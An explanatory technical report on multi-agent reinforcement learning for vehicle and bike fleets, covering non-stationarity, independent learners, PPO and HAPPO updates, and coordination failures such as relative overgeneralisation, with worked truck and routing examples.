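# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for fleets of vehicles and bikes: shared learning and coordination failures

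## The fleets, the learning agents and the basic terms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each one tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually takes the better-rewarded actions more often. The method suits fleets because their vehicles use the same streets and serve the same demand, so whether a move is good for one vehicle often depends on where the others are going.

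### Three fleets, one decision each

A bike-sharing customer may find no bike to rent at a station, or no free dock when returning one. Operators therefore send trucks to carry bikes from full stations to empty ones, which is called rebalancing. Liang, Jena and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Rebalancing in Bike-Sharing Systems*, cite a count of over 1,900 systems in 2022, with close to 9 million bikes. The decision each time a truck arrives at a station is how many bikes to load or unload and where to drive next.

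On a ride-hailing platform, dispatch assigns cars to requests that have already come in, while repositioning moves idle cars to where the platform expects requests. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, studied repositioning with data from the Chinese platform Didi Chuxing. They divided the map into hexagonal cells and the day into 144 ten-minute intervals. In each interval, an idle car can stay in its cell or move to one of the six neighbouring cells.

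In an automated vehicle, software chooses the route, the manoeuvres, or both. For a route, it might choose between the motorway and the road through town, and the travel time on each depends on how many other vehicles take it. A manoeuvre decision, such as whether to hold speed at a merge or open a gap, takes a second or two.

In this report, an agent is a single decision-maker that learns. It is usually a truck or a car, but in some studies it is the coordinator of a city zone.

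### Reinforcement learning with a single truck

A single truck's problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) build up from a few parts in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the bikes at every station, the time of day, and the truck's position and load. The action is the choice of load and next station. Transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state, given the current state and action. Here they mostly reflect where customers rent and return bikes. The reward is a single number. Liang and colleagues define it as the negative of the demand lost since the last decision, so preventing three failed rentals raises the reward by three.

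The truck starts out knowing neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. What it has to learn is a policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, and a good policy is one with a high expected discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of a reward now. Albrecht and colleagues treat γ as part of the problem rather than a setting to tune, because changing it can change the best policy. In their example, a Mars rover can reach its base down a short, steep slope or by a longer, safer route. The best policy is to take the longer route when γ = 0.95 and the slope when γ = 0.5. A low γ would similarly bias a truck toward the nearest empty station over preparing for the evening rush.

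The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the best achievable action values could simply pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in 1992, estimates them from experience. After each step the agent corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

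Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the truck's estimate for some action is 4, and the reward this time counts successful rentals. The truck takes the action, six people rent bikes, and the best estimate in the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted best estimate is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. With α = 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 10.5, from 4 to 4.65.

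The agent also has to try actions that look poor, since its estimates may be wrong. A common method is to act at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that looks best. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the rules of the environment stay fixed. The last condition matters a good deal once there is a second learner.

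A table of Q-values only works for small problems. Sixty stations with 20 docks each have 21⁶⁰ possible inventories, an 80-digit number, even before including the state of the truck and the time. Researchers therefore replace the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimated value for each action.

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through action values. The network outputs the probability π(a | s) of each action directly, and training adjusts its parameters θ after the fact:

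θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's average result from that state. The action becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

In actor-critic methods, a second network supplies that average. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(s), the expected return from state s. The advantage is then roughly r + γV(s′) − V(s). With a reward of 6, γ = 0.9, a value of 5 for the next state and a value of 8 for the present one, the advantage is 10.5 − 8 = 2.5, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it took. The critic is used only in training, so a truck on the road can run the actor alone, and several of the remedies for fleets depend on that.

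### Two trucks make a Markov game

A Markov game extends the decision process to several agents. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953 and called them stochastic games. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts its history of learning in these games with Michael Littman's 1994 work. A Markov game for two bike trucks has the following parts.

| Part of the game | With two bike trucks |
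|---|---|
| Agents 1, …, n | Truck 1 and truck 2 |
| State s | Bikes at every station, time of day, position, destination and load of each truck |
| Action set Aᵢ of agent i | Numbers of bikes that truck i can load or unload, combined with the stations it can drive to next |
| Joint action a = (a₁, a₂) | What both trucks do at one moment |
| Transition T(s′ \| s, a) | Probability of each next state, given both trucks' actions |
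| Reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′) | Minus the rentals and returns lost during the step, the same number for both trucks |
| Discount factor γ | Weight of later losses against present ones |

With several agents, the transition and the reward now depend on the joint action. Suppose two trucks carry five bikes each, and the harbour and museum stations are empty. Over the next step, five customers will come to the harbour and three to the museum. If the trucks split up, every customer gets a bike and the reward is 0. If both drive to the harbour, the three museum customers go without and the reward is −3. If both drive to the museum, the reward is −5. The value of sending truck 1 to the harbour is therefore 0 or −3, depending on where truck 2 goes.

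The table assumes that every truck can observe the full state. That is plausible for a fleet whose operator tracks stations and trucks, but much less so for a car at a junction, which has only its own sensors. The general model for the car's situation is the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent acts on its own incomplete observation.

### One controller for the whole fleet

Central learning, as Albrecht and colleagues call it, treats the fleet as a single agent that picks the joint action. In theory, if all agents share one reward and the controller sees the full state, ordinary Q-learning on joint actions has the same convergence guarantee as it does for a single agent.

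The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. In the London bike experiments in *Adaptive Value Decomposition* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each truck chooses among 15 nearby stations and 11 load sizes, from unloading five bikes to loading five, which gives 15 × 11 = 165 actions. Two trucks have 165² = 27,225 joint actions, three have about 4.5 million, and four have 165⁴ = 741,200,625. A controller that learns a value for each joint action of four trucks would need over 741 million outputs for every state, while four trucks that each evaluate their own actions need 4 × 165 = 660 in total.

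Ride-hailing has far more joint actions: a thousand idle cars with seven options each have 7¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 846 digits. Idle cars in the same cell are interchangeable, so a controller could decide only how many to send from each cell to each neighbour. Lin and colleagues considered this too, but judged it intractable for deep reinforcement learning, partly because the controller must never send more cars from a cell than it contains.

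This arithmetic rules out a controller that learns a separate value for every joint action, but central control is still possible. A matching algorithm can pair a thousand cars with a thousand requests without listing the combinations, and such methods are competitive with learned policies. Liang and colleagues instead shrink the problem by having the model decide for one truck at a time, whenever one arrives at a station, with the status of the whole fleet still included in its input.

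### Independent learners, and Tan's hunters

The opposite approach is independent learning. Each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. This avoids the joint-action problem because no learner has to handle a joint action.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) was an early test of what agents lose by learning alone. It compared hunters that learned alone with hunters that cooperated in one of three ways. The hunters chased randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter saw only a limited area around itself and learned by Q-learning.

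Some hunters told each other what they saw. This helped when they could see far enough, but it slowed training when their sight was short, because a hunter could not keep the prey in view long enough for its partner to learn to follow. Other hunters shared a policy or passed on the full record of a successful hunt. They learned faster than independent hunters but ended up no better at hunting. Faster learning is still worth having for a fleet operator, since simulation time costs money.

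In Tan's joint task, two hunters had to be at or next to the same prey to capture it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters each learned to run straight at one. They chose the same prey only some of the time, by chance, and their performance kept fluctuating however long they trained. Hunters that could see their partner had many more states to explore and started out slower, but they overtook the independent hunters and stayed ahead. The same trade-off applies to bike networks, where information about other agents makes coordination possible but enlarges the problem each agent has to learn.

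*SACHI* (2026), a paper on coordination in cooperative teams, lists independent training and the single joint-action agent among early approaches that scale poorly as agents are added. Much of the later work takes a middle course, central training with separate execution, in which agents train with information about the whole fleet but act on their own observations.

### Shared goals, opposed goals and equilibrium

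The two bike trucks have one owner and one goal, so it makes sense to give them a team reward, computed from the whole fleet's result, rather than a local reward, computed from each agent's own result. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) makes a similar distinction between agents that aim for the highest group total, even if they collect individual rewards, and agents that each maximise their own return, which it calls the "greedy" case.

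Automated vehicles from different households are closer to the greedy case. Their goals are partly opposed, since each household wants its own trip to be short, but they all want to avoid a crash. Ride-hailing falls in between. The platform aims to maximise the total value of orders served, while each driver wants fares. Even a platform that controls every car may train the cars on local rewards, because those are easier to learn from.

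When agents have their own rewards, the natural stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with the game of Chicken, in which two vehicles heading for a collision each choose to stay on course or leave it. If one stays and the other leaves, the one that stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both leave, each gets 6, and if both stay, each gets 0. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one vehicle always stays and the other always leaves. In the third, each stays with probability 1/3, so both stay in one encounter in nine, and each vehicle's expected reward is about 4.67.

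An equilibrium can also be poor for the fleet as a whole. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two idle cars are in a cell where an order worth 10 is about to appear, and an order worth 100 will appear in an adjacent cell. Each car's reward is the average revenue of the cars that arrive in its cell. If both cars move to the adjacent cell, they earn 50 each, and neither would do better by staying for the 10. The fleet earns 100 in total, but would earn 110 with one car in each cell.

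Traffic engineers describe the same gap as the difference between a user equilibrium, in which no driver gains by switching route alone, and a system optimum, in which total travel time is lowest. For example, 100 cars might choose between a long road that always takes 20 minutes and a short one that takes n/5 minutes when n cars use it. If all 100 take the short road, each trip takes 20 minutes and nobody gains by leaving it, so this is a user equilibrium, with a total of 2,000 minutes. The system optimum is 50 cars on each road, which reduces the total to 50 × 10 + 50 × 20 = 1,500 minutes. Drivers will not keep to this split on their own, because any driver on the long road could save nearly ten minutes by switching.

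A common goal removes that conflict of interest, but learning together is still hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four reasons: non-stationarity, credit assignment, coordination and scale. The problem of scale is the number of joint actions. Non-stationarity means that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are also learning, so truck 1's estimate for the harbour goes out of date whenever truck 2 changes its behaviour. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. When both trucks drive to the harbour and receive the same −3, that number does not show which one should have gone to the museum.

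## Why separately learning vehicles face a changing environment

Truck 1 does not control truck 2's action a₂, so the transition probabilities it faces are an average over truck 2's policy:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum runs over all of truck 2's actions. The transition function T stays fixed throughout training because the streets and customers follow the same rules. But truck 2 is learning, so π₂ changes, and P₁ changes with it. Truck 1's expected reward is also an average over truck 2's actions, so it can change too. In a larger fleet, the product of all the other vehicles' policies replaces π₂, and an update by any of them can change both P₁ and truck 1's expected reward.

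In the harbour and museum example, let p be the probability that truck 2 drives to the museum. Truck 1 can then expect −3(1 − p) from the harbour and −5p from the museum.

| Truck 2 goes to the museum with probability | Value of the harbour for truck 1 | Value of the museum for truck 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| 0.2 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

Truck 1's best action switches from the harbour to the museum when p falls below 3/8, although nothing about the city has changed.

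Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires fixed rules, so it doesn't apply when other agents are also learning. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but add that independent Q-learning has often worked well in practice. The environment becomes stable if the other agents' behavior does, but problems arise when agents keep changing in response to each other.

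### Two trucks that keep swapping

Suppose both trucks drove to the harbour yesterday, and each plans today's trip assuming the other will repeat yesterday's. Each expects −3 at the harbour and 0 at the museum, so both drive to the museum and lose five rentals. The next day, both reason the same way and return to the harbour. As long as the trucks follow this rule, their rewards alternate between −3 and −5, an average of −4, whereas splitting up would give 0 every day.

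The swapping stops if only one truck may change its plan each day. Truck 1 moves to the museum, truck 2 stays at the harbour, and neither would do better by moving again. Random exploration can also end the swapping if one truck happens to stay put, but a later exploratory trip to the other truck's station can start it again.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) uses the same back-and-forth to explain a more general result. Its agents keep a probability for each option and, after every round, multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the option's cost rises. With a very high fixed learning rate, two agents that start from the same probabilities almost always end up in a two-step cycle. If the two options have different cost functions, the probabilities can move chaotically. This happens because the steps are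 so large that each agent corrects fully for a situation the other is correcting at the same time. A slightly different update formula converges in every congestion game, and earlier work had shown that randomised versions of the first formula converge when the learning rate is small enough.

### Independent Q-learning and stale experience

Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives every vehicle its own copy of the single-agent method. With neural networks, one round of training goes like this:

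1. Each truck feeds its own observation o into its own network and picks an action from the estimates, or occasionally at random.
2. The simulator carries out all the actions together. Each truck stores its observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay memory.
3. Each truck draws a random batch of old records and computes a target for each one, r + γ max Q(o′, a′). It uses an older copy of its network for this, so that the targets do not move at every step.
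4. Each truck adjusts its network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets.

Replay memory helps a single agent because the agent can reuse each experience many times and does not fit its network only to the latest events. But when several agents learn at once, an agent's memory fills with results that depended on policies the others have since dropped.

Suppose half of truck 1's records come from a period when truck 2 went to the museum with probability 0.9, and half from the present, when the probability is 0.2. If truck 1 tried both stations equally often in each period, its records average −1.35 for the harbour and −2.75 for the museum. It will therefore choose the harbour, although against truck 2's present policy the expected loss is 2.4 rentals at the harbour and only 1 at the museum.

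Foerster and colleagues tested two remedies in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, three units against three and five against five, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They found that even a plain replay memory worked better than none. Without it, the networks overfitted to what the agents did once exploration had declined. Simply removing the memory is therefore a poor solution for Q-learning.

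Their first remedy reweights old records. With each record, the training program stores the probability that the other agents would act as they did. When an agent reuses the record, the program multiplies the record's error by the current probability divided by the stored one. In the truck example, old records in which truck 2 went to the museum get a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and those in which it went to the harbour get 0.8/0.1 = 8. With these weights, the old records of truck 1's harbour trips average 0.1 × 8 × (−3) = −2.4, which is the current value of those trips.

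The correction is noisy because a few records with large weights dominate the average. The noise grows with fleet size, since each weight is a product with one ratio for each other vehicle. If ten other trucks each contribute a ratio of 2, the weight is 1,024. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. The formula is only approximate when agents see only part of the state, as they did in these battles. Reweighting slightly improved results for networks with no memory of earlier observations, but made little or no improvement for recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step.

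The second remedy tags each record with the training iteration and exploration rate at the time it was made. The network receives both as extra inputs, so it can learn different values for different stages of training. This "fingerprint" greatly improved results for networks without memory. Recurrent networks gained less, and nothing in the three-against-three battles, because they could already distinguish early experience from late by how randomly the units moved. The tag adds little computation, but it gives only the stage of training, and the agent must infer from that what the others were doing. The tests had at most five learners.

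### Independent PPO and small steps

In independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), an actor-critic method, each vehicle collects a batch of experience by acting on its current policy for a while. It then computes advantages from the rewards using its own critic, which takes only that vehicle's observations as input. The vehicle uses these advantages to update its policy over several passes through the batch, then discards the batch before collecting the next.

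For each record, the vehicle maximises

min( λA, clip(λ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ), where λ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

The ratio λ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the vehicle collected the batch. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c. If c is 0.2, the advantage is positive and the car originally chose the motorway with probability 0.5, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.6.

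PPO uses clipping to keep a single agent from changing its policy too far on the evidence of one batch. In a fleet, clipping also slows the change that each vehicle causes for the others. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) splits the shift in one agent's transition probabilities into parts, one for each agent's update. It shows that, for agents with a team reward, improvement is still guaranteed if the total change across all policies is small enough. If N agents share that total equally, each gets 1/N of it, so a limit that allows each of five vehicles a change of 0.1 allows each of fifty only 0.01.

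The StarCraft experiments are consistent with the analysis. When the clipping parameter c was 0.1, returns rose steadily, but at 0.5 or 1.0 learning soon stalled, especially in battles with 10 or 27 agents. Clipping does not strictly enforce the limit, and with c = 0.3, ratios reached 1.6. Very small values also hinder learning. At 0.01, the agents barely improved even in teams of five and eight. Splitting the limit equally among a fleet of a thousand cars would make each car's steps tiny.

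### Twenty-two drivers and two routes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested independent learners and several centrally trained ones on about the simplest road network that could cause the learners problems. Every simulated day, 22 drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination. Route 0 is shorter, but its drivers must give way to those on the longer Route 1 where the routes meet. Departure times never change, and the same set of route choices always produces the same travel times.

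The network has two user equilibria. If everyone takes route 0, the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds, which is the system optimum. If everyone takes route 1, it lasts 65.9 seconds, but no driver gains by switching alone to route 0, where traffic must give way.

The simulated humans first chose routes for 200 days, until their choices had settled. The researchers then replaced one of them with an automated vehicle whose reward was its negative travel time. The vehicle found the best route with all three algorithms tested: deep Q-learning, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay memory. Because the other 21 drivers did not change their behavior, this vehicle faced an ordinary single-agent problem.

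Learning vehicles then replaced ten of the 22 human drivers, while the other twelve stayed on their old routes. Each learning vehicle observed its departure time and how many earlier vehicles had taken each route. Seven algorithms were each trained for 200 updates of 40 days, a total of 8,000 days, or nearly 22 years of commuting. Only IPPO and MAPPO, a related algorithm whose critic uses information from the whole fleet, found the best joint plan. With the other five, the share of vehicles on the right route kept fluctuating around half.

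The table gives average travel times in seconds after training for runs that began with everyone on route 0. ISAC and MASAC are the independent and centrally trained versions of SAC, and VDN and QMIX use value decomposition.

| Algorithm | Automated vehicles, humans fixed | Humans, fixed routes | Everyone, humans fixed | Everyone, humans adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only, before the change | – | 53.1 | 53.1 | – |
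| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| VDN | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| IQL | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| MASAC | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 68.1 |

Even the algorithms that succeeded learned slowly. IPPO and MAPPO needed about 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to settle on route 0. In runs that began with everyone on route 1, they matched the humans' choice after about 1,000 days. Ten vehicles with two routes each have only 1,024 possible combinations of routes, so a central planner testing one a day could have tried them all in less than three years.

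When the runs began on route 1, the five unsuccessful algorithms mostly slowed their own vehicles, which averaged between 77.5 and 84.2 seconds, compared with 69.9 with IPPO. The humans stayed on the priority road and took about 61 seconds, slightly less than they did with IPPO.

Some algorithms began to fail in smaller fleets, at three to five learning vehicles. IQL and ISAC had trouble with as few as four.

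The last column of the table comes from runs in which the human drivers also reacted, switching to the other route with a probability of 10%. IPPO and MAPPO still converged, but the system drifted away from the optimum towards route 1, a stable outcome that is worse for everyone. Their averages were higher than those of QMIX and IQL, which never converged. An algorithm's success with human drivers whose behaviour is fixed is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a road where people respond.

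Psarou and colleagues suggest that SAC is unstable because it combines old data with neural networks, and that VDN and QMIX did poorly because they are built for teams, while these vehicles had selfish rewards. Their settings also fit the stale-experience explanation, since all five methods that failed used a replay memory and the two that succeeded, IPPO and MAPPO, did not. But IPPO and MAPPO also clip their updates, and no run separated the effect of clipping from that of having no replay memory.

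*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, shows how strongly the value of route 0 depends on the other vehicles' choices. In one set of choices it examines, one vehicle on route 1 delayed a vehicle on route 0 by 21 seconds, and another delayed it by 9.6 seconds. The second departed after the delayed vehicle, which therefore could not have observed that choice before making its own. While the others are still exploring, route 0 looks slower than it would be if everyone used it.

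In the follow-up, selfish learners again fell short of the optimum, but learners whose reward included the delay each vehicle caused to others came close to it within a few hundred days. The 6,000 days therefore seem less likely to be a fixed property of the network.

### Learning at different speeds

If simultaneous change is the problem, agents can learn one at a time. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches in a small estimation problem. Three agents each get a noisy reading of a hidden number and multiply it by a factor K of their own. The team's estimate is the average of the three results. With the noise level they chose, an agent's best factor is

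K = 2 − ⅔ × (sum of the other two factors)

and the best common value is 6/7, or about 0.86. If all three start at 1 and adjust together, they move to 0.67, then 1.11, 0.52 and 1.31, further from the answer each time. If they adjust in turn, all three are within 0.04 of it after three rounds.

Taking turns to learn works in general when the agents share a reward. Each agent improves the team's result or leaves it unchanged while the others keep their policies fixed, so the result never falls, and since it is bounded, it must converge. But the agents may settle on a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even though two could improve it together. Taking turns is also slow because only one agent learns at a time.

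Nekoei and colleagues therefore let one agent learn at a fast rate while the others learn at a slow one, and pass the fast rate to another agent after a set number of steps. The agents take turns learning if the slow rate is zero, and the method becomes ordinary independent learning if the two rates are equal. On 12 cooperative tasks with two to ten agents, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for IPPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for IQL. Some of IPPO's largest gains came in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, which is the closest of the tasks to a vehicle fleet. IQL scored almost zero on two of the three warehouse tasks with or without the method.

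The gains are modest, and the method adds two settings to tune, the second learning rate and the switching period. When Nekoei and colleagues gave both versions of Q-learning the same 50 tuning trials, the two-speed version won on 7 of 10 tasks. The agents also need a shared schedule, set in advance. A single operator can arrange that for its trucks, but cars from competing manufacturers would need a common protocol.

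### Updating in turn from one batch

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of two updates that are each sensible alone but together lower the reward. Two agents each draw a random number around their own mean, and both receive the product of the two numbers as a reward. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The first agent gains by raising its mean and the second by lowering its own. If both move at once by 1, the largest step the example allows, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the second agent instead waits for the first to move, it now gains by raising its mean too, so the means become 0.75 and 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

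Small steps would also have avoided the loss. If both agents move by 0.1 simultaneously, the reward improves to −0.0225, in line with the analysis by Sun and colleagues. But if they keep taking such small steps, both means approach zero, where neither agent has any reason to move and the reward stays at 0.

Kuba and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). All agents first collect one batch of experience together, and a central critic estimates the advantage of each joint action. The program then puts the agents in a random order, and the first agent makes a clipped PPO update. Before the second agent updates, the program multiplies each advantage by the first agent's new probability for the action it took, divided by its old one. If truck 1 has raised its probability of going to the harbour from 0.5 to 0.6, the program multiplies truck 2's advantages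 by 1.2 where truck 1 went to the harbour and by 0.8 where it did not. It multiplies the third agent's advantages by the ratios of both earlier agents, and so on through the fleet. The agents do not collect new experience between updates, so HAPPO needs much less simulation than training each agent to completion before starting the next.

The theorem behind HAPPO guarantees that the team's expected return never falls from one iteration to the next. It also guarantees that the joint policies the process settles towards are Nash equilibria, if every update order has some chance of occurring. Both guarantees assume a single team reward, agents that see the full state, and exact advantages for every state and joint action. HAPPO itself works from samples and uses clipping instead of the theorem's penalty on large policy changes. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later narrowed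 this gap between the theorem and the algorithm by showing that the clipped objective fits a more general scheme with its own guarantees. A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for the team. The theorem also does not cover the 22-driver network, because each automated vehicle there minimised its own travel time instead of sharing a team reward.

In the original tests, HAPPO beat IPPO and MAPPO at controlling simulated robots whose limbs were separate agents, while in StarCraft HAPPO and MAPPO both won every battle. A large fleet would be harder because a thousand cars would need a thousand sequential updates for every batch, and the last car's advantages would be multiplied by a product of 999 ratios, which would be noisy in the same way as Foerster's weights.

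Researchers are still developing methods in which agents update in turn. *HCPO* (2025), which proposes another multi-agent method, cites several variants published since HAPPO. *HALight* (2026) uses HAPPO-style updates in random order, but its agents are traffic signals, which stay in one place and are fewer than the cars they serve.

Studies of vehicles have mostly used a simpler form of turn-taking, in which the humans learn first and then stop. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach on the real street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. Once the human drivers have settled, it fixes each one's route probabilities and trains the automated vehicles against them. In Ingolstadt, selfish routing by 40% of vehicles raised the travel times of the others by 1.7%. The human drivers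 could not respond to that delay, so the figure leaves out the kind of adaptation that disrupted IPPO and MAPPO on the two-route network.

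## How learners settle on a poor joint plan

Trucks that share a reward can settle on a bad joint plan and stop changing their policies. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied Q-learners that repeatedly play the same small game for a common reward. They found that the probability that the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium approaches 1 if the learners meet Q-learning's usual conditions on the learning rate and on trying every action, and if exploration fades towards zero. However, the equilibrium they reach may be much worse than the best one.

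### Two trucks in the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game" is the standard example. Suppose two trucks each choose one of three plans every morning, without knowing what the other will choose. Plans 1 and 2 each need both trucks, one to empty full stations and one to fill empty ones. If one truck follows plan 1 and the other plan 2, they undo each other's work and the operator loses 30 rentals. Plan 3 is a short local round that does little good and no harm. Both trucks receive the day's gain or loss in rentals as their reward:

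| | Truck 2: plan 1 | Truck 2: plan 2 | Truck 2: plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1: plan 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Truck 1: plan 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Truck 1: plan 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, truck 2 chooses at random, so truck 1's estimate for each plan is close to the average of that plan's row. These averages are (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for plan 1, −5.7 for plan 2 and 1.7 for plan 3. Truck 2 learns the column averages, −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both trucks therefore begin to favour plan 3, and together they earn 5.

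The trucks don't both stay on plan 3, because that pair of choices is not an equilibrium. Once truck 2 sticks to plan 3, truck 1 learns that plan 2 brings a reward of 6. Truck 2 can then raise the reward to 7 by switching to plan 2 as well. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed these steps and stopped at 7.

The trucks can discover the payoff of 11 only if both try plan 1 on the same day. Suppose each truck explores on 10% of days and then picks one of the three plans at random. Both try plan 1 on about one day in 900. For each of those days, there are about 28 on which truck 1 tries plan 1 while truck 2 follows plan 2, and they lose 30 rentals each time. If truck 2 used only plans 1 and 2, plan 1 would be truck 1's best choice only if truck 2 followed it on more than 73% of days.

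This trap is called relative overgeneralisation. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) define it as agents preferring a poor equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the poor one do better against arbitrary actions by the others. They add that it can arise only if each agent has at least three actions; each bike truck in the London experiments had 165. This minimum may be why the problem often doesn't appear in small tests.

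Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe their partner's actions and learn a value for each joint action. In a simple matching game, these agents did only slightly better than independent learners. They still weighted the joint-action values by how often the partner had chosen each of its actions.

Policy-gradient methods can also settle on a poor joint plan. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows this analytically for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, and attributes it to the methods searching only near the current joint action. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found the problem in experiments with both value-based and policy-gradient methods. To address it, they first train agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer the learned values and stored experience to the real task. This helped HAPPO, among other methods.

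### Five causes of failed coordination

Several problems can lower the fleet reward, and a low reward alone is not enough to identify which one the learners have. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes five, which the truck examples can illustrate.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowed equilibrium | Mismatches make the best joint plan look bad | Plan 1 averages −6.3 against a random partner |
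| Pareto-selection | Agents mix parts of different, equally good joint plans | Both trucks drive to the harbour |
| Non-stationarity | The other agents' policies change | The harbour loses value as truck 2 learns to go there |
| Stochasticity | Agents mistake chance for an effect of their partners' choices | A concert doubles demand on one day |
| Alter-exploration | One agent's experiments disturb what the others learn | Truck 2 tries plan 2 and spoils truck 1's estimate for plan 1 |

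Relative overgeneralisation comes from a shadowed equilibrium, a good joint plan where one agent's deviation can bring a lower reward than any single agent's deviation from a worse plan. Exploration by other agents, called alter-exploration, makes the problem worse and becomes more frequent as the fleet grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.05, that is about 10% for two trucks and 92% for fifty.

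Reducing exploration over time helps, but the pace is hard to get right. Matignon and colleagues tested plain Q-learners in another of Claus and Boutilier's games, with two best joint plans worth 10 and a penalty of 100 for mixing them. A "temperature" controlled how randomly the agents acted. When it fell by 0.3% per round, 97% of runs ended on a best plan. Faster reductions lowered that share to 62% at 1% per round and to zero at 10%. A slower reduction of 0.2% also lowered it, to 73% in runs of the same length.

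### Choosing between equally good plans

The harbour and museum problem has two best joint plans: truck 1 goes to the harbour and truck 2 to the museum, or the other way round. Neither plan loses any rentals, but both trucks must follow the same one.

Ordinary learners often settle on one of two equally good plans by chance. If truck 1 happens to visit the harbour more often at first, the museum looks better to truck 2, and truck 2's visits to the museum then make the harbour look better to truck 1. Claus and Boutilier saw this in a game where two agents received a reward of 10 if their choices matched and 0 otherwise. The agents coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half the trials.

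Agents that judge an action by its best possible result can have more trouble. The best result is 0 for both the harbour and the museum, so neither truck has a reason to prefer either place. If both choose at random every day, they collide half the time and lose an average of two rentals a day. Claus and Boutilier found a similar weakness when they based exploration on best-case values alone. Their agents did much better when they also considered how likely the partner was to make the matching choice.

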